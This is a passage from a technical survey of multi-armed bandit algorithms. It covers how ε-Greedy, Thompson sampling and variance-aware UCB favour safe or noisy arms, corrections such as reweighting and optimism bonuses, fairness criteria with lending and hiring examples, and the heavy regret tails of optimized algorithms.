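Good luck tends to raise $u$ above ½, which makes the square root smaller than 1 and weakens the effect of $w$. Bad luck lowers $u$ and strengthens it. Since $w$ averages zero, the average of $p$ falls below ½. For small noise, the noisy arm's average share works out at about

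$$\frac12 - \frac{\sigma^2}{3\pi},$$

where $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and the algorithm assumes a standard deviation of 1 for every arm.

In Kalvit and Zeevi's example $\sigma$ is ½, which gives the noisy arm about 47% of the pulls on average, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points between runs. This is an approximation, not a theorem, but it suggests that this version of Thompson sampling is slightly risk-averse. The cause resembles the one in ε-Greedy, since an arm that has bad luck gets fewer of the pulls that could correct it. The effect is far weaker because Thompson sampling responds to how far an arm is ahead as well as which arm is ahead, and it pulls a trailing arm much more often than ε-Greedy does. The tilt is also small compared with the variation between runs, so a single run would give almost no evidence of it.

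To make the shares predictable, Halder and colleagues propose multiplying the variance of each draw by a factor $\gamma_T$ that grows faster than $\ln\ln T$ but more slowly than $\sqrt{\ln T}$. The spread of the draws then outgrows the random error in the averages, as UCB's bonus does, and the probability of pulling each of two tied arms tends to ½. Their simulations use $\gamma_T = 4(\ln T)^{0.4}$, which is about 9.7 for 10,000 rounds. With that value, the arm that leads by 0.02 in the earlier example would have a 63% chance of the next pull instead of 84%.

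The proof outline assumes a variance of 1, but in the tied case the variance only affects a bound on how far the averages can stray. Other finite variances, even unequal ones, would therefore change a constant and leave the limit at ½. The extra exploration also leads to more pulls of inferior arms, which raises regret by at most a factor of about $\gamma_T$.

### Variance-aware UCB and the noisier arm

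UCB1 uses the same bonus for a nearly constant arm as for a very noisy one, although a few pulls reveal the mean of a nearly constant arm. UCB-V, which Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári introduced in 2007, corrects this by estimating each arm's standard deviation $\hat\sigma_a$ from its rewards. In the version that Fan, Han and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Precise Asymptotics and Refined Regret of Variance-Aware UCB*, the bonus is

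$$\max\left( \hat\sigma_a \sqrt{\frac{\rho \ln T}{N_a}},\; \frac{\rho \ln T}{N_a} \right).$$

The second term protects against underestimating the variance. A coin that lands heads three times in a row looks like a constant arm, and without the second term its bonus would be zero.

As with UCB1, the algorithm keeps the arms' totals close together, so tied arms end up with nearly equal bonuses. When both arms have enough pulls for the first term to be the larger one,

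$$\sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{\rho\ln T}{N_1}} = \sigma_2\sqrt{\frac{\rho\ln T}{N_2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{N_1}{N_2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2} .$$

Tied arms therefore get pulls in proportion to their variances. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1, the noisier arm eventually gets 25 pulls for each pull of the safer one. UCB1 equalises the pull counts, whereas variance-aware UCB equalises the standard errors of the averages, and a noisier arm needs more pulls to reach the same standard error. With $\rho = 2$, the ratio is about 11 to 1 after 10,000 rounds, because the second term still determines the safer arm's bonus. After a million rounds it is 25 to 1.

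A constant arm gets even fewer pulls, because its bonus always comes from the second term and shrinks like $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the other arm has standard deviation $\sigma$, the constant arm gets only about $\sqrt{\rho\, T \ln T}/\sigma$ pulls. Against the coin that pays 0 or 1, that is about 8% of 10,000 rounds and 1% of a million. On these two arms, the risky arm's share under variance-aware UCB tends to one, the opposite of what happens under ε-Greedy. Variance-aware UCB pulls the coin more often only because the coin's mean takes longer to estimate, not because its payoffs can be larger.

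This tendency can outweigh a small advantage in the mean. If the safe arm's mean is higher by $\Delta$, the algorithm keeps the coin's bonus equal to $\Delta$ plus the safe arm's bonus. The table shows the solution to this equation for the same coin and a safe arm that always pays $½ + \Delta$, with $\rho = 2$ and a million rounds. The calculation ignores random variation in the coin's payoffs.

| Gap in favour of the safe arm | Safe arm's share, UCB1 | Safe arm's share, variance-aware UCB |
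|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 1.7% |
| 0.003 | 68% | 28% |
| 0.005 | 77% | 73% |

When the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.001, the noisier arm gets more than 98% of the pulls even though its mean is lower. The resulting regret is about 980, compared with about 430 for UCB1.

Fan and colleagues find that the outcome depends on whether the gap is above or below a critical value, $\sigma\sqrt{\rho\ln T/T}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisier arm. For the coin and a million rounds, this value is about 0.0026. When the gap is clearly below it, the nearly constant arm's pulls grow only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, so its share tends to zero as $T$ grows. When the gap is clearly above it, the nearly constant arm gets at least a fixed share of the pulls.

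A revision of October 2026 illustrates the problem with a million rounds, $\rho = 2$ and a nearly constant arm that is better by about 0.001. The other arm is less noisy than the coin, and the better arm's share of the pulls has not yet vanished. The equation puts that share at about 26%, compared with about 60% under canonical UCB.

This is consistent with the no-regret guarantee because the critical gap shrinks as $T$ grows. If the actual gap is fixed at 0.001, the critical gap falls below it after about 8 million rounds, and the safe arm then gets most of the pulls.

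At the critical gap the split becomes unpredictable. For the coin and a million rounds, a gap of 0.0026 would give the safe arm about 13% of the pulls if the coin's average equaled its mean. The average typically deviates from the mean by about 0.0005, which lowers the safe arm's share to about 5% if the average is too high and raises it to about 32% if it is too low. Fan and colleagues prove that this uncertainty persists as the horizon grows. The probability that the safe arm gets at most on the order of $\sqrt{T}\ln T$ pulls does not vanish, and neither does the probability that it gets at least on the order of $T/\sqrt{\ln T}$. Canonical UCB's shares are predictable at every gap.

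### Why a variance bonus lowers regret

The reason to use the variance in the bonus is that it reduces the number of pulls an algorithm spends on inferior arms. UCB stops pulling an inferior arm regularly once its bonus has shrunk to about the size of the gap. For canonical UCB this takes about $\rho\ln T/\Delta^2$ pulls, whatever the variance. For variance-aware UCB it takes about

$$\rho \ln T \cdot \max\left( \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},\; \frac{1}{\Delta} \right),$$

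where $\sigma$ is the inferior arm's standard deviation.

Suppose two arms both have a standard deviation of 0.1, and one has a mean 0.05 lower than the other. Over a million rounds with $\rho = 2$, UCB1 pulls the worse arm about 9,000 times, for a regret of about 450. Variance-aware UCB pulls it about 550 times, for a regret of about 27. The 2026 revision compares variance-aware UCB with UCB using a canonical bonus, which is smaller than UCB1's by a factor of $\sqrt2$. It proves that for fixed reward distributions the ratio of variance-aware UCB's regret to canonical UCB's converges to $2\max(\sigma^2, \Delta)$. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most ¼, so variance-aware UCB eventually has the lower regret whenever the gap is below ½.

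This result assumes a fixed gap as the horizon grows. If the gap shrinks along with the critical value and the better arm is nearly constant, the order reverses, and variance-aware UCB has at least twice the regret of canonical UCB. The 0.001 gap in the table shows how this can look at a finite horizon.

The variance of the best arm also matters, and a preference for noisy arms can reduce regret when the best arm is noisy. Suppose the inferior arm has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a gap of 0.002, again over a million rounds. Variance-aware UCB has a regret of about 134 if the best arm is constant and about 26 if the best arm has a standard deviation of 0.5. The noisy best arm lowers regret because its bonus stays large, so the inferior arm's total seldom exceeds the best arm's. UCB1's regret is about 740 in both cases.

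Fan and colleagues turn this effect into a worst-case bound. If the best arm has standard deviation $\sigma_1$ and the inferior one $\sigma_2$, regret is, up to a constant, at most

$$\min\left( \sigma_2,\; \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1} \right)\sqrt{T\ln T} .$$

Earlier bounds contained only $\sigma_2$. Because the constants in the proof are loose, the stated bound improves on them only when $\sigma_1$ is more than 16 times $\sigma_2$, though the formula shows the correct direction of the effect. When the best arm is the safe one, the minimum is $\sigma_2$ and the bound reduces to the older form. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma_2$ cannot exceed ½, so even then the worst-case regret grows no faster than that of canonical UCB.

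## Removing the preference for safe arms, and whether to do so

ε-Greedy comes to favour lever A because lever B's total moves quickly when it is above zero and slowly when it is below. Haupt and Narayanan propose two changes to the number that the algorithm compares across arms. One makes B's total move equally fast on both sides of zero, and the other adds a bonus that brings neglected arms back. Each can restore an even choice between tied arms, at the cost of more exploration.

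### Dividing by the square root of the probability

Reweighted ε-Greedy records the probability $\pi_s$ with which it chose the arm it pulled in round $s$. It then replaces the arm's plain average by

$$\frac{1}{N_a(t)} \sum_{s \le t,\; a_s = a} \frac{r_s}{\sqrt{\pi_s}} .$$

A reward from an unlikely pull therefore counts for more. Lever A always pays 0, so its score stays at 0, and B leads whenever B's reweighted sum is positive. In a round where the algorithm pulls B with probability $\pi$, the sum moves with that probability, and the variance of a move is $\sigma^2/\pi$. The variance per round is

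$$\pi \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi} = \sigma^2 ,$$

whether B is ahead or behind. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the sum moves in 95% of rounds by about ±1.03 when it is above zero, and in 5% of rounds by about ±4.47 when it is below. The rarer moves are larger by exactly the amount needed to compensate.

Haupt and Narayanan then apply a central limit theorem for sums whose steps can depend on the past but average zero. The sum divided by $\sqrt t$ tends to a normal distribution centred on zero, so B leads with probability ½. Their theorem covers two arms with mean 0, one of them constant. It states the exploration schedule with a sign slip, as $\varepsilon_t = t^{1/2+\kappa}$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and ½. This exceeds 1 from the second round on, so it cannot be a probability. The appendix to an earlier version has $t^{-1/2+\kappa}$, and the experiments use $t^{-0.49}$.

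The theorem needs this much exploration because no single step may dominate the sum. Measured in standard deviations of the reward, a random pull of a trailing arm moves the sum by about $\sqrt{2/\varepsilon_t}$, and the sum's spread is about $\sqrt t$. With $\varepsilon_t = t^{-0.49}$, one such pull equals 13% of the spread at round 10,000, and the percentage keeps falling. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, it equals 141% of the spread at every horizon, so the sum never becomes approximately normal. In simulations with the slower-decaying schedule, Haupt and Narayanan find that the algorithm chooses a constant arm and an arm uniform on [−1, 1] equally often. With $1/t$, it again favours the safe arm. The slower-decaying schedule makes about 107 random pulls of each of two arms in 10,000 rounds, compared with about 5 for $1/t$.

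Reweighting also failed when Haupt and Narayanan added a third arm that always pays −1. The algorithm chose the safe arm more often than the risky one, and they conclude that the restriction to two arms is crucial. The variance argument does not explain this failure, because it implies that the limit should still be ½. The variance per round is $\sigma^2$ for any $\pi$, and the third arm's score never exceeds −1, so it cannot overtake the safe arm's score of 0. Slow convergence may be part of the explanation. With three arms, a trailing arm gets a random pull only about once in 88 rounds at round 1,000, and that pull counts more than nine times as much as an ordinary one.

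A more serious limitation is that the reweighted version, unlike plain ε-Greedy, can choose differently if every reward rises or falls by the same amount, because the weights inflate the mean as well as the noise. Suppose two arms have means of −0.9 and −1, and the worse arm leads after some unlucky early rounds. The worse arm's rewards get weights close to 1, so its score settles near −1. The better arm gets only random pulls, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each of its rewards is multiplied by 4.5, which gives it a score near −4. The algorithm can then stay on the worse arm forever, so it is not no-regret. Haupt and Narayanan prove the no-regret property only for a best arm that always gives a reward of 0, and their two simulations of it use best arms with positive means. When means are positive, the inflation raises the scores of neglected arms, which probably contributes to the even split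 they find between two arms that both average 0.5.

### Why an unbiased estimate makes the algorithm risk-seeking

A standard way to remove the bias that adaptive sampling creates is to divide each reward by the full probability of the pull. If the algorithm pulls an arm with probability $\pi$ and records $r/\pi$ when it does and 0 when it does not, the record has expected value $\pi \cdot \mu/\pi = \mu$ in every round. The average of these records over all $t$ rounds is therefore an unbiased estimate of the arm's mean $\mu$.

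Haupt and Narayanan simulate ε-Greedy with this weighting on a constant arm and an arm uniform on [−1, 1], and find that it chooses the *risky* arm most of the time. (They divide the sum by the arm's pull count instead of $t$, which does not give an unbiased estimate in general. It makes no difference here, because the safe arm's score is 0 and only the sign of the risky arm's sum matters.)

The size of the effect comes from the formula for oscillating Brownian motion, which assigns the larger share to the side of zero with less variance. The table applies this formula to levers A and B with a constant $\varepsilon$ of 0.1.

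| Each reward divided by | Size of a move, B ahead | Size of a move, B behind | Variance per round, B ahead | Variance per round, B behind | Probability that B leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain ε-Greedy) | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19% |
| $\sqrt\pi$ | 1.03 | 4.47 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| $\pi$ | 1.05 | 20 | 1.05 | 20 | 81% |

Full weighting exactly reverses the asymmetry. If B's sum is −10, one lucky random pull takes it to +10, and its lead then shrinks in steps of about 1, so B's leads last longer than its deficits. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the probability that B leads tends to one.

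The expected value of B's sum is zero in all three rows, so the differences come entirely from how the sum spreads around zero. Removing the bias from an estimate is therefore a different task from removing the preference between arms. Denrell's Bayesian learners also illustrate this, since their beliefs are correct on average but they mostly prefer the sure payoff.

*Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) uses square-root weights for a different purpose, analysing data collected by a bandit algorithm. The weights remove the algorithm's changing probabilities from a key term in the variance of the estimates. Without them, that term can be unstable when several arms are tied.

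### Adding a bonus for neglected arms

Optimistic ε-Greedy keeps the plain average and adds a bonus like UCB's. In its non-random rounds, it pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a(t) + \rho \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a(t)}} .$$

Here $\rho$ is outside the square root, so UCB1 corresponds to $\rho = \sqrt2$. Haupt and Narayanan describe the bonus as a drift towards the origin. Whenever the algorithm pulls an arm, that arm's bonus shrinks and the others' bonuses grow slightly, so any lead gradually disappears even if the averages do not change.

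Suppose the algorithm has pulled each lever 100 times, B's average is −0.1, and $\rho = 2$. B gets its next pull after about 61 more rounds. Under plain ε-Greedy with $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, half of all runs would have no random pull of B before round 800. B would also need ten more wins than losses to catch up with the other lever.

Under Haupt and Narayanan's theorem, the algorithm is risk-neutral for any number of arms if $\rho$ is above some threshold and $\varepsilon_t$ tends to zero. The random pulls can be arbitrarily rare because exploration comes from the bonus. They sketch a proof that adapts the equal-split theorem for UCB, which concerns shares of pulls within a run.

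In the simulations, a bonus with $\rho = 2$ makes the algorithm neutral between arms uniform on [−0.25, 0.25] and [−1, 1], with a third arm that always returns −1. It does the same for arms uniform on [0.25, 0.75] and [0, 1]. (A caption in the 2026 version reports that the algorithm favors the safer arm, but the text and the earlier version both report neutrality.) With $\rho = 0.02$ the algorithm is not neutral. That run also replaced the noisy safe arm with a constant one, but the size of the bonus is enough to explain the result. After 1,000 rounds split evenly, the bonus is about 0.002, and the standard error of the risky arm's average is about 0.026. The bonus would take more than $10^{360}$ rounds to match the standard error.

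The correction also works outside ε-Greedy. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, prove that Thompson sampling gives any number of tied arms equal shares if it either widens its draws or adds a bonus to their centres. Halder and colleagues had shown this for wider draws with two arms. As with UCB1, the predictable shares also keep the usual confidence intervals valid, so no reweighting is needed. Yan and Zhong note that the extra exploration can grow as slowly as $\ln\ln\ln T$. Exploration that grows this slowly adds little regret in the limit but would have little effect in practice, because $\ln\ln\ln T$ is only about 1.2 after a trillion rounds.

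### Fairness criteria for arms

If the arms represent people or groups, a preference between equally good arms looks like unequal treatment. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, made this into a constraint. Their algorithm must satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$, in every round and for every pair of arms,

$$P(\text{pull } a \mid \text{history}) > P(\text{pull } a' \mid \text{history}) \quad\text{only if}\quad \mu_a > \mu_{a'} .$$

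Haupt and Narayanan describe Joseph and colleagues' condition as equivalent to risk neutrality in the earlier version of their article, and as a finite-time variant of it in the 2026 version. The condition is considerably stricter than either description suggests. It applies to each history and each round, whereas risk neutrality concerns the probability of a pull averaged over all histories, in the limit. An algorithm that tosses a coin once to choose an arm and then always pulls that arm is risk-neutral but violates the condition. Both corrections to ε-Greedy also violate it, because in almost every round they pull one of two tied arms with probability close to one.

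An algorithm that meets the condition has to give arms equal chances until it can tell them apart. Joseph and colleagues' FairBandits keeps a confidence interval for each arm and plays uniformly at random among all arms connected to the current leader by a chain of overlapping intervals. An arm can therefore stay in play even if its interval lies far below the leader's. With two arms of equal mean, the intervals always overlap with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the algorithm then always plays each arm with probability 1/2.

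This increases regret when the arms are not tied. For two arms with means of 0.5 and 0.6 and $\delta = 0.01$, the intervals take about 9,600 rounds to separate, by which point the regret is about 480. UCB1 would have a regret of about 88 over 10,000 rounds. The added regret grows quickly with the number of arms $k$. Joseph and colleagues prove that any fair algorithm can have constant regret per round for about $k^3$ rounds, whereas unconstrained algorithms need only about $k$ rounds before their average regret starts to fall.

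*Bandit Allocational Instability* shows that a predictable split limits how low worst-case regret can be, even without a fairness constraint. For any algorithm whose worst-case regret grows more slowly than $T$, the product of that regret and the worst-case standard deviation of an arm's pull count is at least of order $T^{3/2}$. Low regret requires that an arm's expected pulls drop steeply when it becomes slightly worse. The algorithm cannot distinguish a slightly worse arm from a tied one, so in some runs it must treat a tied arm as worse. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* proves the bound for every finite horizon, with a constant that does not depend on the number of arms.

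On a platform where the arms are creators and the pulls are traffic, an algorithm that is risk-neutral across runs may not satisfy the creators, because each experiences only one run. *Bandit Allocational Instability* considers a platform that minimises regret plus the standard deviation of traffic raised to a power that reflects the creators' dislike of volatility. If the power is above 2, the platform does best to stop learning and divide the traffic evenly.

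Not every fairness criterion requires an even split between tied arms. Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, require an algorithm to choose each arm with the probability that its reward would be the highest in that round. In their example, one arm always pays 1 and the other pays 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The algorithm must split its pulls 60 to 40, although the first arm has the higher mean, so it loses an average of 0.08 per round indefinitely. The rule splits pulls evenly between levers A and B. But lever C, which pays a little with probability 0.9 and loses a lot with probability 0.1, beats lever A in nine rounds out of ten, so it would get 90% of the pulls despite having the same mean.

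### Lending, hiring and recommendations

Haupt and Narayanan's main argument for neutrality is that passing over noisy options can harm people. A lender's algorithm might reject minority applicants whose credit histories are more variable, even if they are as likely to repay as others. A recommendation system might suppress unusual content. A shopping platform might favour its own products because it measures their quality more accurately. Haupt and Narayanan offer these as possible applications and give no data on any deployed algorithm.

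In these examples, the preference for safe arms can arise only with rewards that can differ in spread when their means are equal, such as viewing time, ratings or profit per loan. Whether a user clicks or a borrower repays a loan is a yes-or-no outcome, so two arms with the same success rate have identical distributions and neither is safer.

In lending, the safe arm is more naturally the decision to reject, which always pays 0. Suppose loans to two groups both earn 0.1 on average. In one group, 60% of loans gain 0.5 and the rest lose 0.5. In the other, 55% gain 1 and the rest lose 1. An algorithm that learns about each group separately and never explores would eventually reject the first group in 67% of runs and the noisier group in 82%. Higher variance therefore makes wrongful exclusion more likely, but a lender that learns only from the loans it makes would often exclude both groups.

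Evidence on credit supports parts of this story. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to mortgage records. They estimate that the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others, mainly because of thinner credit files, and that making the scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates by about half. However, this is noise in a prediction of default, and the lender in their model knows how precise each score is and does not run a bandit algorithm. Their result shows that noise can exclude people from credit, but not that ε-Greedy's mechanism is responsible.

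Research on missing data comes closer to the mechanism. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model firms that each hire the worker who looks best on past data. The groups have equal skills and equal noise, but one is smaller. Firms sometimes underestimate the minority early on and then hire too few minority workers to correct the error, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of hires. Komiyama and Noda show that a subsidy that works like a UCB bonus makes regret sublinear, and that the government can withdraw it once there is enough data. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) similarly finds that lending thresholds can stay too high if the lender never tests applicants below them. It proposes limiting how far below the threshold the lender explores and how often, because each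 test can cost money.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) uses a large firm's records to compare the firm's recruiters with two algorithms for choosing whom to interview.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share of those selected who are eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
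| Algorithm without exploration | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with a UCB bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

The bonus changed who got interviews far more than it changed the hiring rate. Li and colleagues had to estimate the hiring rates because they could observe outcomes only for people the firm had interviewed. The result shows how optimism affects applicants the algorithm knows little about. It does not test risk aversion, because the outcome is again yes or no.

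### Objections to neutrality

The preference for safe arms does no harm when only the total reward matters and the arms are exactly tied. An advertiser choosing between equally effective banners, for example, has no reason to care which one the algorithm prefers. The preference does matter when an arm represents someone who benefits from being chosen. It also matters when the risky arm is slightly better, because the same mechanism can then keep ε-Greedy on the worse arm for a long time, which increases regret.

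A user may also want low variance. If the arms are treatments, ε-Greedy's tendency to favour safe arms would suit someone who gives priority to the worst-off patients. But this tendency is unreliable, because the algorithm doesn't account for the size of the stakes and eventually abandons the safe arm for any arm with a higher mean. It can also favour a safe arm that is worse by more than the user would accept. A user who dislikes variance would do better with an objective that specifies how much mean reward to give up for a given reduction in variance.

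The remaining objection is that "risk aversion" is the wrong name for this preference. ε-Greedy's preference disappears if the algorithm observes what every arm would have paid, whereas a risk-averse person would still choose lever A with full information. Dividing by a power of the pull probability can also remove or reverse the preference without changing how the algorithm values a payoff. These facts suggest that the algorithm is avoiding options it has stopped learning about. This reading fits Haupt and Narayanan's recommendation that credit algorithms allow for having less information about minority applicants.

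Their definition refers only to choices, so the name is accurate in the sense that the algorithm pulls the safe arm more often. It is misleading as an explanation, because a designer who thought the algorithm disliked risk might try the wrong remedy and change how it values payoffs, for example by rewarding gains more than proportionally. On levers A and B, counting a gain as 1.1 instead of 1 would give B a higher mean. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, however, B would still fall behind early in most runs and get only a handful of random pulls in the first 10,000 rounds, so the algorithm could stay on A for a very long time. More exploration addresses the cause, which is that B gets too few pulls after it falls behind.

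## How unevenly regret is distributed across runs

An ε-Greedy run that abandons arm B after bad luck loses no mean reward if the arms are tied, but if B is better, it loses the gap between their means in every round it doesn't pull B. Expected regret averages over all runs, so it doesn't show how bad a single run can be. Suppose two arms differ in mean by 0.5 and the horizon is 10,000 rounds. An algorithm that pulls the worse arm exactly 100 times in every run always has a regret of 50. Another algorithm has the same expected regret if it pulls only the better arm in 99% of runs and only the worse arm in the other 1%, where its regret is 5,000.

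The tail of the regret is the probability $P(R(T) > x)$ that a run's regret exceeds a large value $x$. Here $R(T)$ is the pseudo-regret, which leaves out the noise in the payoffs. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári warned that UCB algorithms look less attractive when this risk is taken into account (*Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, 2007). Later work found how heavy the tail is and what must be given up to make it lighter.

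### The tail of an optimized algorithm

Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins bound exactly, so that their expected pulls of inferior arms are as few as a uniformly good algorithm can manage in the long run. They call such algorithms optimized. Examples are Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB that builds its bonus from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For many families of rewards, including normal rewards with a known variance, they prove that

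$$P(R(T) > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for all $x$ between a small power of $T$ and a fixed fraction of $T$. The sign ≈ compares powers only: the logarithm of the probability, divided by $\ln x$, tends to −1.

The bad runs start with bad luck for the best arm. For normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1, KL-UCB's bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln t/N_a}$, the same as UCB1's. Suppose the better arm's first $n$ rewards average $m$ below the mean of the worse arm. The algorithm then returns to it only when its bonus has grown to about $m$, which happens when $\ln t = nm^2/2$. Neglect until round $T$ therefore requires $nm^2 = 2\ln T$. These rewards lie $m+\Delta$ below the better arm's own mean on average, so the probability of such a start is roughly

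$$\exp\left(-\frac{n(m+\Delta)^2}{2}\right) = T^{-(1+\Delta/m)^2}.$$

With a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, 18 rewards averaging 1 below the worse arm's mean would be enough, with an exponent of −2.25. A single reward 4.3 below that mean would also be enough, with an exponent of −1.25, so a few extremely low rewards are a more likely cause than many moderately low ones. As $T$ grows, the single reward has to be more extreme, so $\Delta/m$ shrinks and the exponent approaches −1.

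Unusually high rewards from the worse arm are very unlikely to cause large regret. They would have to keep that arm's average too high over a number of pulls proportional to $T$, and the probability of this falls exponentially in $T$. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with large regret, the worse arm's average is close to its true mean.

### The change-of-measure argument

Like the proof of the Lai–Robbins bound, the proof compares two problems, but it lowers the mean of the best arm instead of raising the mean of an inferior one. Let the means be $\mu_1 > \mu_2$, and let $d(\mu,\mu')$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between reward distributions with means $\mu$ and $\mu'$.

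1. Lower the mean of arm 1 to some $\tilde\mu$ below $\mu_2$. In the altered problem arm 2 is best, so an optimized algorithm pulls arm 1 only about $\ln T / d(\tilde\mu,\mu_2)$ times and spends nearly all its rounds on arm 2.
2. In the original problem, a run like this would be a disaster. The two problems differ only in the rewards of arm 1, and each pull of that arm makes the run less likely under the original problem by a typical factor of $e^{-d(\tilde\mu,\mu_1)}$.
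3. Multiplying these factors over all pulls of arm 1 gives the disaster a probability of at least about
$$T^{-d(\tilde\mu,\mu_1)/d(\tilde\mu,\mu_2)} .$$

For normal rewards the exponent is $-\left(\frac{\mu_1-\tilde\mu}{\mu_2-\tilde\mu}\right)^2$, the same expression as for the unlucky start, and it tends to $-1$ as $\tilde\mu$ tends to $-\infty$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that regret exceeds $cT$ is at most the expected regret divided by $cT$, which is of order $\ln T/T$, so it cannot be much larger than $1/T$.

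In this argument, the chance of a disaster depends on how many times the algorithm pulls an arm that looks bad. With about $\ln T$ such pulls, that chance is a negative power of $T$. To make it much smaller, the algorithm has to test apparently bad arms more often in every problem.

### What rare runs add to expected regret

Expected regret is the area under the tail,

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] = \int_0^\infty P(R(T) > x)\,dx, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_1^T \frac{dx}{x} = \ln T .$$

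A tail of exactly $1/x$ would therefore add $\ln T$ to the expected regret, the same order as the whole Lai–Robbins regret. Each tenfold range of $x$ contributes about 2.3. Suppose regret is at least 1, has a tail of $1/x$ and is capped at 10,000. Its mean is about 10.2. One run in a thousand has a regret above 1,000, and these runs supply about a third of the mean. A simulation of 100 runs would have about a 90% chance of including no such run, and its average regret would usually be too low.

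Fan and Glynn's result concerns only the power of $x$ in the tail, so it allows slightly thinner tails such as $1/(x\ln^2 x)$, which contribute negligibly to the expected number of pulls. The tail of an optimized algorithm must be a little thinner than a fixed multiple of $1/x$. Fan and Glynn prove that a typical run pulls an inferior arm close to the Lai–Robbins number of times. The expected number of pulls has the same limit, so rare runs can add only an amount that is small relative to $\ln T$.

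The tail cannot be much heavier if expected regret is to stay logarithmic. If an algorithm for normal rewards explored 10% less, its tail would fall like $x^{-0.9}$ and its expected regret would grow at least about as fast as $T^{0.1}$, which eventually exceeds any multiple of $\ln T$. Fan and Glynn use this reasoning to give a new proof of the Lai–Robbins bound.

Rare runs affect the standard deviation of regret much more than its mean. With normal rewards, a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, Fan and Glynn's formulas for typical runs give a regret of about 37, with a standard deviation of about 17. Over all runs, the average of $R(T)^p$, for any $p$ above 1, grows roughly at least as fast as $T^{p-1}$. For $p=2$, this means that the standard deviation over all runs grows almost as fast as $\sqrt T$, while the standard deviation over typical runs grows only like $\sqrt{\ln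 T}$.

### Rewards with lighter tails

The exponent is −1 when the ratio of divergences in step 3 can come arbitrarily close to 1, a property Fan and Glynn call discrimination equivalence. The normal family and the family they build from the uniform distribution on [0, 1] have this property. The family of rewards that are always 0 or 1 does not, because the worst possible reward is 0 and a single 0 is never strong evidence.

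For two coins with means of 0.5 and 0.4, KL-UCB does not pull the better coin again until about round 9,800 if its first 18 pulls all give 0. The chance of this is about one in 262,000, well below $1/T$ for 10,000 rounds. In the limit, the exponent of the regret tail is $-\ln 0.5/\ln 0.6$, or −1.36. It approaches −1 as the gap between the means closes, and is −1.07 for means of 0.42 and 0.4. So even some coin problems have a regret tail close to $1/x$.

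With more than two arms, an algorithm can play the third-best arm for most of a run only if both better arms happen to give unusually low rewards. For discrimination-equivalent rewards, the tail exponent for the third-best arm is −2, so most runs with very high regret come from playing the second-best arm.

Panda and Agrawal extend the analysis to families in which the mean does not determine the whole distribution, such as all distributions on a bounded interval, or all distributions for which a moment of some fixed order above 1 stays below a known limit. For a generalised KL-UCB that attains the Lai–Robbins bound on such classes, they prove that the regret tail falls at least as fast as $1/x$, again comparing only powers of $x$. Neither class is discrimination equivalent, so Fan and Glynn's lower bound permits a lighter tail than $1/x$, and the exact exponent remains open. Panda and Agrawal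 do find the exponent when rewards can take only a known, finite set of values, where it matches the lower bound.

An algorithm that is optimal for a larger class of reward distributions can have a lighter regret tail because it explores more. In a larger class, many more distributions with a high mean could have produced an arm's bad rewards, so the algorithm needs more evidence before it neglects the arm.

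### Underestimated noise and dependent rewards

An algorithm has to assume something about the noise in the rewards, and the tail is sensitive to this assumption. Suppose KL-UCB assumes normal rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, but the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$. Fan and Glynn prove that the tail then falls like

$$x^{-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2} .$$

If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the probability that regret exceeds $x$ is about $1/\sqrt x$, and expected regret grows at least about as fast as $\sqrt T$ instead of $\ln T$. An assumed variance 10% too low gives growth of about $T^{0.1}$. Simulations with a gap of 0.1 and true variances of up to four times the assumed one agree with the formula. Only the best arm's variance matters, because very large regret occurs only when that arm's rewards are unluckily low.

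Dependence between successive rewards has a similar effect, even if the algorithm assumes the right distribution for each reward. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best arm returns 1 in 80% of its pulls in the long run and the next-best arm in 70%. If the rewards are independent, the exponent is −1.34. If instead the best arm returns 1 with probability 0.875 after a win and 0.5 after a loss, its losses come in streaks. The exponent is then −0.58, and expected regret grows at least about as fast as $T^{0.42}$.

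### Paying for a lighter tail with more exploration

Fan and Glynn make the regret tail lighter by exploring more than the Lai–Robbins bound requires. If KL-UCB divides the divergence in its bonus by $1+b$, its expected regret rises by a factor of $1+b$, and the tail falls at least as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$. They also prove that any algorithm whose tail falls this fast in every problem must have at least $1+b$ times the Lai–Robbins regret. For normal rewards, the extra exploration also protects against a variance up to $1+b$ times the assumed one.

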